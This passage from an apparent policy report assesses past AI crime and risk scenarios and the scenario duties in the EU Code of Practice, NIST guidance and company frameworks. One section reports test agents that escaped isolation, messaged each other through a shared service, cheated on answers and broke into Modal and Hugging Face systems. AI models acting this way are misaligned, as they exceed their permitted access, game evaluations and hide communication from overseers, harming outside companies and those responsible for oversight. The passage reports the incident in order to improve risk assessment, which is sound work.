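Another story describes WannaLaugh, ransomware (malware that locks people's devices until they pay). AI methods for finding software flaws first help large companies protect themselves. A year or two later, criminals adopt the same methods, infect hundreds of millions of devices and demand 300 euros from each victim. Countermeasures stop the malware from spreading but disable millions more devices.

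UNICRI reports that over the last two years AI has let attackers automate both malware development and the attacks themselves. AI also carried out most of the work in the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025. This type of attack has therefore occurred, though these examples come after the scenario's five-year horizon. They do not confirm the scenario's outbreak or the damage done by the countermeasures. The countermeasure damage may still be the most useful detail, because it gives defenders a reason to test an emergency fix before sending it to every device.

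The other two stories are harder to score. In one, an assassin uses a bomb hidden in a cleaning robot to kill Germany's finance minister. In the other, police arrest a man after a prediction system flags his angry posts and his purchase of smoke bombs. Someone would have to search police and court records in many countries before concluding that either story had no real match. Any match for the arrest would also need closer checking, because automated surveillance was among the threats that could already have existed in 2018.

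### The crime ranking of 2020

In *AI-enabled future crime* (2020), Caldwell, Andrews and colleagues both described and ranked threats. In February 2019 they brought together 31 people for two days: 14 academics, 10 people from police, defence and other public bodies, and 7 from companies. Small groups placed each crime on a grid with few spaces at the ends and many in the middle, so they had to choose which few crimes were the most extreme.

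The groups did this separately for achievability (a), difficulty of stopping the crime (d), harm (h) and criminal profit (p). The researchers put the results on a common scale with an average of zero and scored each crime as

min(a + d, h + p)

The first sum represents how likely the crime is to succeed, and the second represents how much is at stake. A scam might be easy to commit and hard to stop (a = 1, d = 1) but do little harm and earn little (h = −1, p = −0.5). Its sums would be 2 and −1.5, and its score would be the smaller one, −1.5. A crime therefore ranks high only if both sums are high.

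The article describes 20 crimes, although the number given in its abstract is 18. Impersonation with fake audio or video ranked highest, and five others also ranked high: driverless vehicles used as weapons, tailored phishing, disruption of AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail and AI-written fake news.

That was a good choice. *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime*, which summarises a March 2025 workshop of researchers and practitioners, describes a $25 million fraud in Hong Kong in which criminals used a deepfake video call. But the reasoning behind the ranking fits this fraud less well. The participants in 2019 rated profit as the weakest part of the case for impersonation because they expected it to work better against individuals than institutions, and the Hong Kong victim was a company. One fraud doesn't disprove a claim about what usually works, but a bank that had relied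 on the claim might have protected elderly customers and neglected its own finance department.

Synthetic images of child sexual abuse are also a serious omission from the list of 20 crimes. The 19 threats from 2018 omit them too, while the 2025 workshop and *AI and Serious Online Crime* both give them prominence. Part of the explanation may be that participants in the study by Caldwell and colleagues tended to rank crimes that severely harm single individuals below those that affect society at large. They put AI-assisted stalking in the lowest group for this reason. The participants came mostly from Britain and had more expertise in security than in child protection, so a different group might have noticed the gap.

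Romance scams have no entry of their own. A generous scorer could count them as impersonation and a strict one could count them as a miss, because the 2019 definitions are too broad to settle the question.

It is too early to score the whole ranking. The workshop looked up to 15 years ahead, to about 2034, so a crime that has not appeared does not yet count as a wrong prediction. Some entries will be hard to judge whatever happens. For example, participants rated vehicle attacks as fairly easy to stop because cities already had barriers and traffic restrictions. If such attacks never become common, it will probably be more because of the barriers than the warning.

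### The grading of AI 2027

AI 2027, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, describes a fictional company called OpenBrain whose AI speeds up AI research and becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. It includes enough figures for readers to compare it with what happened. Lifland and Kokotajlo checked its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which the AI Futures Project published in February 2026.

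Overall, progress on the scenario's measurable predictions for 2025 was about 65 per cent as fast as predicted. A later preliminary figure is nearer 75 per cent.

| AI 2027's prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| A score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | The best model scored 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate of $18 billion | OpenAI's reached about $20 billion |
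| Leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this value by October |
| Leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | Lead of 0 to 2 months |

The overall score depends on how the graders combined the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within each category before combining categories. A plain average of all 15 gives 75 per cent, and the median is 84 per cent. This 75 per cent is calculated differently from the later figure. Their choice is reasonable, and it counts in their favour that it makes their own scenario look worse.

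Other judgements are harder to check. AI 2027's original graph of how quickly AI would learn to do long programming tasks contained an error. Actual progress was at 66 per cent of the pace on that graph but 104 per cent of the pace implied by a central run of the project's model. Another low score was for how much AI speeds up software research. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders said this was mostly because the team had changed its estimate of the speed-up at the start. An outside grader might have treated either case differently, so someone outside the team should repeat the exercise.

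The result looks better when compared with those of other forecasters. AI Futures Project cites a survey whose respondents expected a score of 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025; the actual score was 81 per cent. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed how forecasters did in 2025 and concluded that overestimates like the one for SWE-bench should not change their views much as a group.

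However, the grade has limited relevance to the study of harm because it measures the speed of progress. The scenario could get every benchmark right and still be wrong about how an AI system would hurt anyone. One of its few predictions about harm is also hard to score. AI 2027 said that extreme incidents, such as a chatbot telling a user to die, would stop in 2025. That year xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Lifland and Kokotajlo list this as a potential counterexample but are unsure whether it counts, because a footnote had limited the prediction to unprovoked behaviour and users had provoked some of Grok's.

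### The agents that left their tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into outside computer systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, with fewer safeguards than a public product, and OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet and apart from each other. They found a way online through a software service they shared, and left messages for other agents in that service. They then broke into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud platform, and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

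Several documents had anticipated parts of this.

| Part of the incident | Earlier document |
|---|---|
| An AI system earns its reward in a way nobody intended | Research from about 2016, in which an agent playing a boat-racing game collected points instead of finishing the race |
| AI finds and exploits software flaws by itself | Brundage and colleagues (2018), with a criminal in charge |
| Training that teaches an agent to program also makes it a good hacker | AI 2027 (2025) |
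| The victim of a cyberattack learns only later that AI agents nobody controlled were responsible | RAND's Robot Insurgency games (from spring 2025) |

Each scenario only partly matches what happened. In RAND's scenario people die, while the real agents were trying to pass a test. AI 2027 describes the company's model as a good hacker. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded that claim in February 2026, they were unsure how well AI could hack without human help. What the agents did five months later resolved much of that uncertainty.

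The 2018 report could not have matched the whole incident, because it covered only people who use AI to do harm or who attack an AI system, and left the study of unintended harm to other researchers. This was a choice of scope, so calling the omission a failed prediction would be unfair. But a security team that used the report as its only list of dangers would have looked for an intruder rather than a problem with its own test.

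Other parts of the pathway appear in neither the 2018 report nor the 2020 ranking. Agents with separate tasks pooled what they had learned, divided the work and sometimes took on one another's goals. They also rarely gave up. Of the tasks they discussed in their messages, 93 per cent were among the 198, out of 898 in the test, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they kept attacking because they believed the test would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this. Researchers have studied groups of AI agents for years, so a wider search might find earlier papers that described some of these behaviours, but it would be surprising if anyone had described the whole pathway.

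An internal team at OpenAI also saw part of the problem early, when it noticed in late May that an agent was leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know about the messages or understand their significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed and failed to act on several such signs. People can imagine this part of the pathway without knowing anything about AI. The front-desk worker in the pre-mortem was in much the same position, having heard about the wrong date in the first week with nobody to tell.

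The type of failure was familiar, though the particular pathway was mostly new. OpenAI had known for a decade about reward hacking, which means earning a reward in an unintended way, but that knowledge alone did not lead it to ask what its supposedly separate agents had in common. A fault tree might have exposed the software service as a shared cause. That is easier to see in hindsight, however, and an analyst drawing the tree beforehand might also have listed fifty other shared components.

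Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Their analysis is therefore a much better check on OpenAI's account of the attack than on its account of the missed warnings in May and June.

### What incident databases miss

Comparing hundreds of old scenarios with a database of incidents would be a poor way to score them, because of the bias towards well-publicised cases that Ziosi and colleagues warn about.

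Suppose tailored phishing hurts 1,000 people and 40 AI agents escape from tests, but only 1 per cent of the phishing cases and half of the escapes reach a database. The database then contains 10 cases of phishing and 20 escapes. Someone who used it to score the scenarios would conclude that the one about escapes had described the more common problem.

Some victims also cannot tell that AI was involved. Brundage and colleagues warned in 2018 that investigators may struggle to tell an attack that used AI from one carried out by people or simple automation. Someone who loses money to a well-written email will report it as fraud, if they report it at all, so the case may never be added to a list of AI incidents.

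Near misses are even less likely to become public, since nobody outside the organisation has a reason to ask about them. The public learned what OpenAI's staff had seen in May only because the later attack led to an investigation. If the agents had stopped in June, the episode might have stayed inside the company, and a scenario that described it exactly would then have looked wrong. This is a serious loss for anyone testing scenarios, because a near miss can confirm most of a pathway without anybody being hurt.

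Early reports may also get the pathway wrong. In late July, a separate Fortune report (2026) said the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's data. OpenAI's fuller account a month later added that most of the agents already had the answer. A database entry from July would correctly record that an AI agent had broken into a company but could be wrong about why.

A checked database entry is therefore reasonable evidence that a type of harm has occurred, but the lack of an entry is weak evidence that it hasn't. Scorers can also look for missing cases in police records, insurance claims and interviews with the people a scenario describes, though that takes far longer than searching a website.

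### Testing a method in advance

Even a perfect record of what happened would show only whether particular scenarios were right, not which method finds the most real risks. The grading of AI 2027 compares dated predictions with later events but covers one scenario by one team. Gallop and Bischoff's torpedo experiment compared two methods, but on a historical case.

A prospective test would combine the two designs. Researchers could describe a new chatbot to 40 teams before its release and randomly assign each team to draw a futures wheel, hold a pre-mortem, edit a language model's list or simply brainstorm. The teams would submit dated lists, and the researchers would collect complaints, chat records and near misses for two years. Judges who did not know which method had produced each entry would then look for matches between the lists and what the researchers had collected.

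If the company reads the lists during the study, it may prevent the harms they describe, and the best method could end up with the fewest matches. If the researchers keep the lists secret, claimants may suffer harm that somebody had foreseen. The researchers would therefore have to pass on any serious warning and count each time the resulting safeguard caught something. Even then, two years with one chatbot would mostly test how well the methods find common faults. A catastrophe that happens once in fifty years would probably not occur during the study, so a team that had described it perfectly would get no credit.

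## Scenarios in company frameworks and in law

Most developers of the leading AI models have already promised the EU that they will write risk scenarios for these models before releasing them.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that describes one way to do this. Signing the Code is voluntary, and according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may show in other ways that they comply with the Act. The institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* points out that following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

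Scenarios appear in the chapter on safety and security, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Safety & Security Chapter*. The chapter applies only to models "with systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, but warned that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models.

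Under the Code, a risk is systemic if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely through the companies and customers that rely on the model. The welfare chatbot's wrong deadline would not qualify, because a much weaker model could make the same mistake. The developer would not have to write a scenario about it, even if one update misled claimants in a hundred offices.

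For risks that do qualify, signatories promise to work through these steps:

1. **Identify the risks.** The company lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, using sources such as reports of incidents and near misses. It keeps those that meet the definition. It must also include four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
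2. **Write scenarios** for each identified risk.
3. **Model each risk.** Starting from the scenarios, the company works out the pathways by which the risk might materialise.
4. **Estimate probability and severity,** either in numbers or with a label such as "moderate".
5. **Decide whether the risks are acceptable.** The company may proceed with development, release or use only if they are.

The Code covers the second step in one sentence, which commits signatories to developing scenarios that are "appropriate", including in their number and level of detail. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing and mitigating the risk, but sets no minimum. A company could write a page about cyberattacks and argue that this was enough. METR has published a template with example scenarios, but companies don't have to use it.

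The open wording can be defended, because the methods are still developing and a rule that named event trees might have discouraged companies from trying anything better. But officials must now judge each company's scenarios without a clear standard.

The Code doesn't require companies to consult the public either. It lists interviews with laypeople, surveys and community consultations only as possible ways to gather information, along with literature reviews and expert panels.

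### When a scenario affects a decision

A scenario has its clearest effect on testing. Signatories promise to test a model with at least the skill and resources of the attackers in the relevant scenario. Suppose a model succeeds at one step of a cyberattack in 1 per cent of attempts, and the attempts are independent. If the scenario describes an amateur who tries 10 times, the chance of at least one success is

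1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%

If it describes a criminal group that tries 300 times, the chance is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The model is the same in both cases, but a company that imagined only the amateur might release it.

Scenarios can also reduce a company's duties. A company can skip outside testing and the public summary for a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one it has already assessed. One condition is that the company foresees no materially different scenario for the new model, which gives it a reason to write broad scenarios that already cover whatever the next model might do. The other conditions limit this incentive. The new model must score no higher on relevant tests, apart from minor gains that add no material risk, and must have no known differences that would materially increase the risk.

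The effect on release is less direct. Signatories set risk tiers, levels of capability that call for certain safeguards, and compare the model with them. A scenario can help a company decide where to put a tier. It can also help after release, because the company must tell the Commission's AI Office which foreseeable conditions would undermine its reasons for thinking the model safe enough. If one of these conditions occurs, the company has to reassess the model. The conditions resemble the warning signs that Koessler and Schuett recommend.

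### Signatories and enforcement

The European Commission listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Many of the 21 probably have no model advanced enough for that chapter to apply.

Meta did not sign the Code. ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reports that Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, objected in July 2025 that the Code went far beyond the Act. Meta must still assess and mitigate systemic risks if it offers such a model in the EU, but it has not promised to do so by writing scenarios.

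The European Commission gained its powers to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For companies that signed the Code, the Commission has said it will concentrate on whether they follow it.

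The European Commission says the AI Office had already spent a year discussing risk assessment with providers. One official told Tech Policy Press that the office intends to keep up a "constructive dialogue" (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The office is therefore more likely to ask a company with thin scenarios for better ones than to fine it.

### The American framework

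The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and a companion profile for generative AI in 2024. Both are voluntary unless a contract or law requires an organisation to use them.

According to Ziosi and colleagues, NIST recommends that an organisation record why it is developing a system, who has a stake in it and where people will use it, then map the system's effects on individuals, communities and society. NIST's generative AI profile highlights how people behave around AI, including misuse and unsafe repurposing, and recommends testing models to learn about their properties.

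This suits the welfare office better than the EU's Code does, because the office can apply it to its own chatbot. If staff mapped the effects on claimants, they might well think of someone who files late. But they would have to decide for themselves which effects to examine. Ziosi and colleagues note that frameworks like this don't define dimensions such as well-being and fairness precisely enough, so organisations are unsure which to use and how.

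### Scenarios that developers publish

Many developers also explain in their own safety frameworks how they will manage catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI scored 12 of these frameworks on 65 criteria. A score of 0 per cent on a criterion meant that the company had not mentioned the practice, 25 per cent that it had partly addressed it, and 100 per cent that its commitment was exemplary.

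The median overall score was 18 per cent. For risk modelling, which includes writing scenarios, Meta scored 41 per cent, xAI 31 per cent and the others between 4 and 29 per cent.

| Risk modelling criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| The company publishes a model of every risk it covers, with dangerous details removed | Only Meta and xAI published concrete scenarios or causal pathways |
| It has a precise method, such as event trees or fault trees | Meta says it maps causal pathways; xAI says it identifies critical steps |
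| It updates its risk models when testers find something new | No company scored above 10% |
| It rates the severity and probability of each scenario and gives priority to the worst | 0% to 75% |
| Independent experts review the risk models | 0% to 50% |

Meta, which refused to sign the EU's Code, thus had the best score. In one of its scenarios, an AI system attacks a company with up-to-date software and secure staff logins. The system breaks in, finds sensitive data and steals it or demands a ransom, all without human help and for much less than such an attack costs on the black market. Meta also names a capability that would make such an attack possible, the ability to solve difficult hacking challenges as well as a professional.

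A tester can work with this because it specifies the target and a measurable skill. But it is incomplete as a risk scenario in the narrow sense, since it has no particular attacker and doesn't specify how the attacker gets hold of the model or which of Meta's safeguards has failed.

Meta commits to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" one of its scenarios and safeguards don't reduce the risk enough. The word "uniquely" means that if a rival's model already makes the attack possible, Meta could argue that its own model adds nothing. Ziosi and colleagues warn that when companies compare themselves with competitors, the total risk can rise without anyone noticing.

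xAI published a pathway of five steps by which someone could use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon. Stelling and colleagues call this the best practice in the industry and the only actual risk model in any of the frameworks. A pathway divided into steps should help a company decide where to put its safeguards. Yet xAI scored 5 per cent for its treatment of risks, the lowest of the 12 companies, partly because it described its safeguards so vaguely.

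Cohere, a Canadian developer, left the risk from AI systems that act autonomously or copy themselves out of its framework, partly because research on such systems often lacks clear threat models, or scenarios of harm. This reasoning is circular if companies are among those who should write the scenarios. Cohere has signed the Code, so it would have to consider loss of control for any AI model that the safety chapter covers.

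#### How much the scores mean

Stelling and colleagues assessed only what companies had written. A company would score well if it published good scenarios and ignored them, and badly if it kept excellent ones private. The scores also measure whether a commitment exists, not its quality. For example, Cohere earned the 75 per cent for setting priorities because it rated the likelihood and severity of various harms, although the criterion describes doing this for risk models, which Cohere did not do.

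SaferAI has an interest in the results, because it helped G42, an Emirati company, write the framework that came third overall, and it promotes the kind of risk modelling that its criteria reward. The researchers disclose their work for G42 and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check the scoring. Some details are also out of date, because in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy they had assessed.

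The results are still useful because they show how little outsiders can find out. Scores were lowest for having a process to find kinds of risk a company had not already listed, which is where scenario methods should help most. No company scored above 10 per cent on this measure.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own. Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what would count as a violation. The law may encourage companies to promise less, since it is much easier to violate a commitment to model five named scenarios before each release than a statement that the company "may consider" threat modelling.

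### Capabilities and surroundings

Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and how it tends to behave. The frameworks are less systematic about the tools the model can use, who has access to it and how other companies build it into their products. The researchers classify this gap, along with the failure to list misuse scenarios, as a shortcoming in implementation, meaning that companies haven't done what experts broadly agree they should.

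Two models with the same score on a hacking test need different scenarios if one answers questions in a chat window and the other has internet access and an owner who runs a thousand copies at once. A threshold based only on the test would not distinguish between them. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were skilled hackers, but they also shared a software service, which no hacking score would have revealed.

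The Code only partly corrects this. It lists access to tools, the number of users and the level of human oversight as sources of risk, so a signatory should consider them in its scenarios. But signatories must define their risk tiers by capability, and other criteria are optional. A company could therefore write a careful scenario about a thousand connected agents and then base its release decision on how well a single agent can hack.

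Ziosi and colleagues add that safeguards are harder to justify when a company ties them to a capability level rather than to a concrete harm. For example, telling an engineer that a model must not have internet access because it "reached level three" doesn't explain what harm the restriction is meant to prevent.

### How much to publish

Keeping scenarios private, as Carpenter and colleagues suggested for some stories, stops criminals from learning from them, but outsiders can't correct them either. A hospital's security manager, for example, might notice that a company's cyberattack scenario assumes backups that most hospitals don't have.

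The problem arises mainly with deliberate misuse. The welfare office could publish its whole scenario about the wrong deadline after removing anything that identified a claimant. For a cyberattack, a company could publish the type of attacker, the target, the order of the steps and the safeguards it relies on. It could withhold the name of the vulnerable software and the prompts that got past the model's refusals. Readers could then point out what the company had overlooked, such as dishonest employees, without learning how to repeat the attack.

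Signatories of the Code give the AI Office a report on each model, and may remove from it only what national security law requires them to. They publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They can remove details from the summary to protect their safeguards or sensitive commercial information. The commercial reason is easier to abuse, because almost any embarrassing scenario might help a competitor. Companies could reduce suspicion by marking each removal and stating which reason applied.

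The alternative to publication is to let a few qualified people read everything. The Code already requires most signatories to give independent evaluators access to their models, and the evaluators agree to protect confidential information. But their task is to test the model, so they might confirm that it can't carry out the attack in the scenario and never be asked whether that was the right attack to worry about. Anthropic's earlier policy mentioned independent validation of threat models, but only for the security of its models, not for its main risks.

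That leaves the AI Office, which needs enough experts to read the reports critically. The experts who led the drafting wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. In 2025 they also said that nobody there had the job of following new developments in AI and considering how they affected the office's work. An official who has never thought about swarms of agents is unlikely to notice that a company's scenarios omit them.

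### Evidence that a scenario made a difference

A company can write good scenarios without changing its plans. To show that a scenario affected its decisions, the company would need a record of what it changed as a result.

| What changed | Convincing evidence |
|---|---|
| A test | The scenario has an earlier date than the test, and the testers used the tools and number of attempts it describes |
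| A safeguard | The company added the safeguard after writing the scenario, and a test shows that the attack succeeds less often with it |
| A release | A record from before the decision shows the original plan, the scenario that raised doubts and the new plan |

The AI Office should receive some of this. Signatories must explain how they ran their tests, compare the risk with and without safeguards, and describe how they decided to proceed. But they normally submit the report when they release the model, after testing it. A company could therefore write the scenario to fit tests it had already run. The office can ask for records of key decisions, and dated drafts would show whether the scenario was written before the tests.

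A delay alone would be weak evidence that a scenario changed a company's decision, because companies postpone products for many reasons and citing safety makes them look good. Stronger evidence would be a company that planned to release a model with internet access, wrote a scenario in which criminals used that access, and then released the model without it.

Sometimes a company changes the standard instead. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. The final framework, released in August, had no such thresholds. xAI gave outsiders no way to tell whether it removed them because of Grok 4. A dated explanation of the change would have helped.

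Serious incidents will be a harder test of these scenarios. Signatories must report the chain of events that led to an incident and any related pattern of near misses. The AI Office can compare that chain with the scenarios the company wrote before release. If one of them described the same chain, the office can ask which test or safeguard the company changed because of that scenario.
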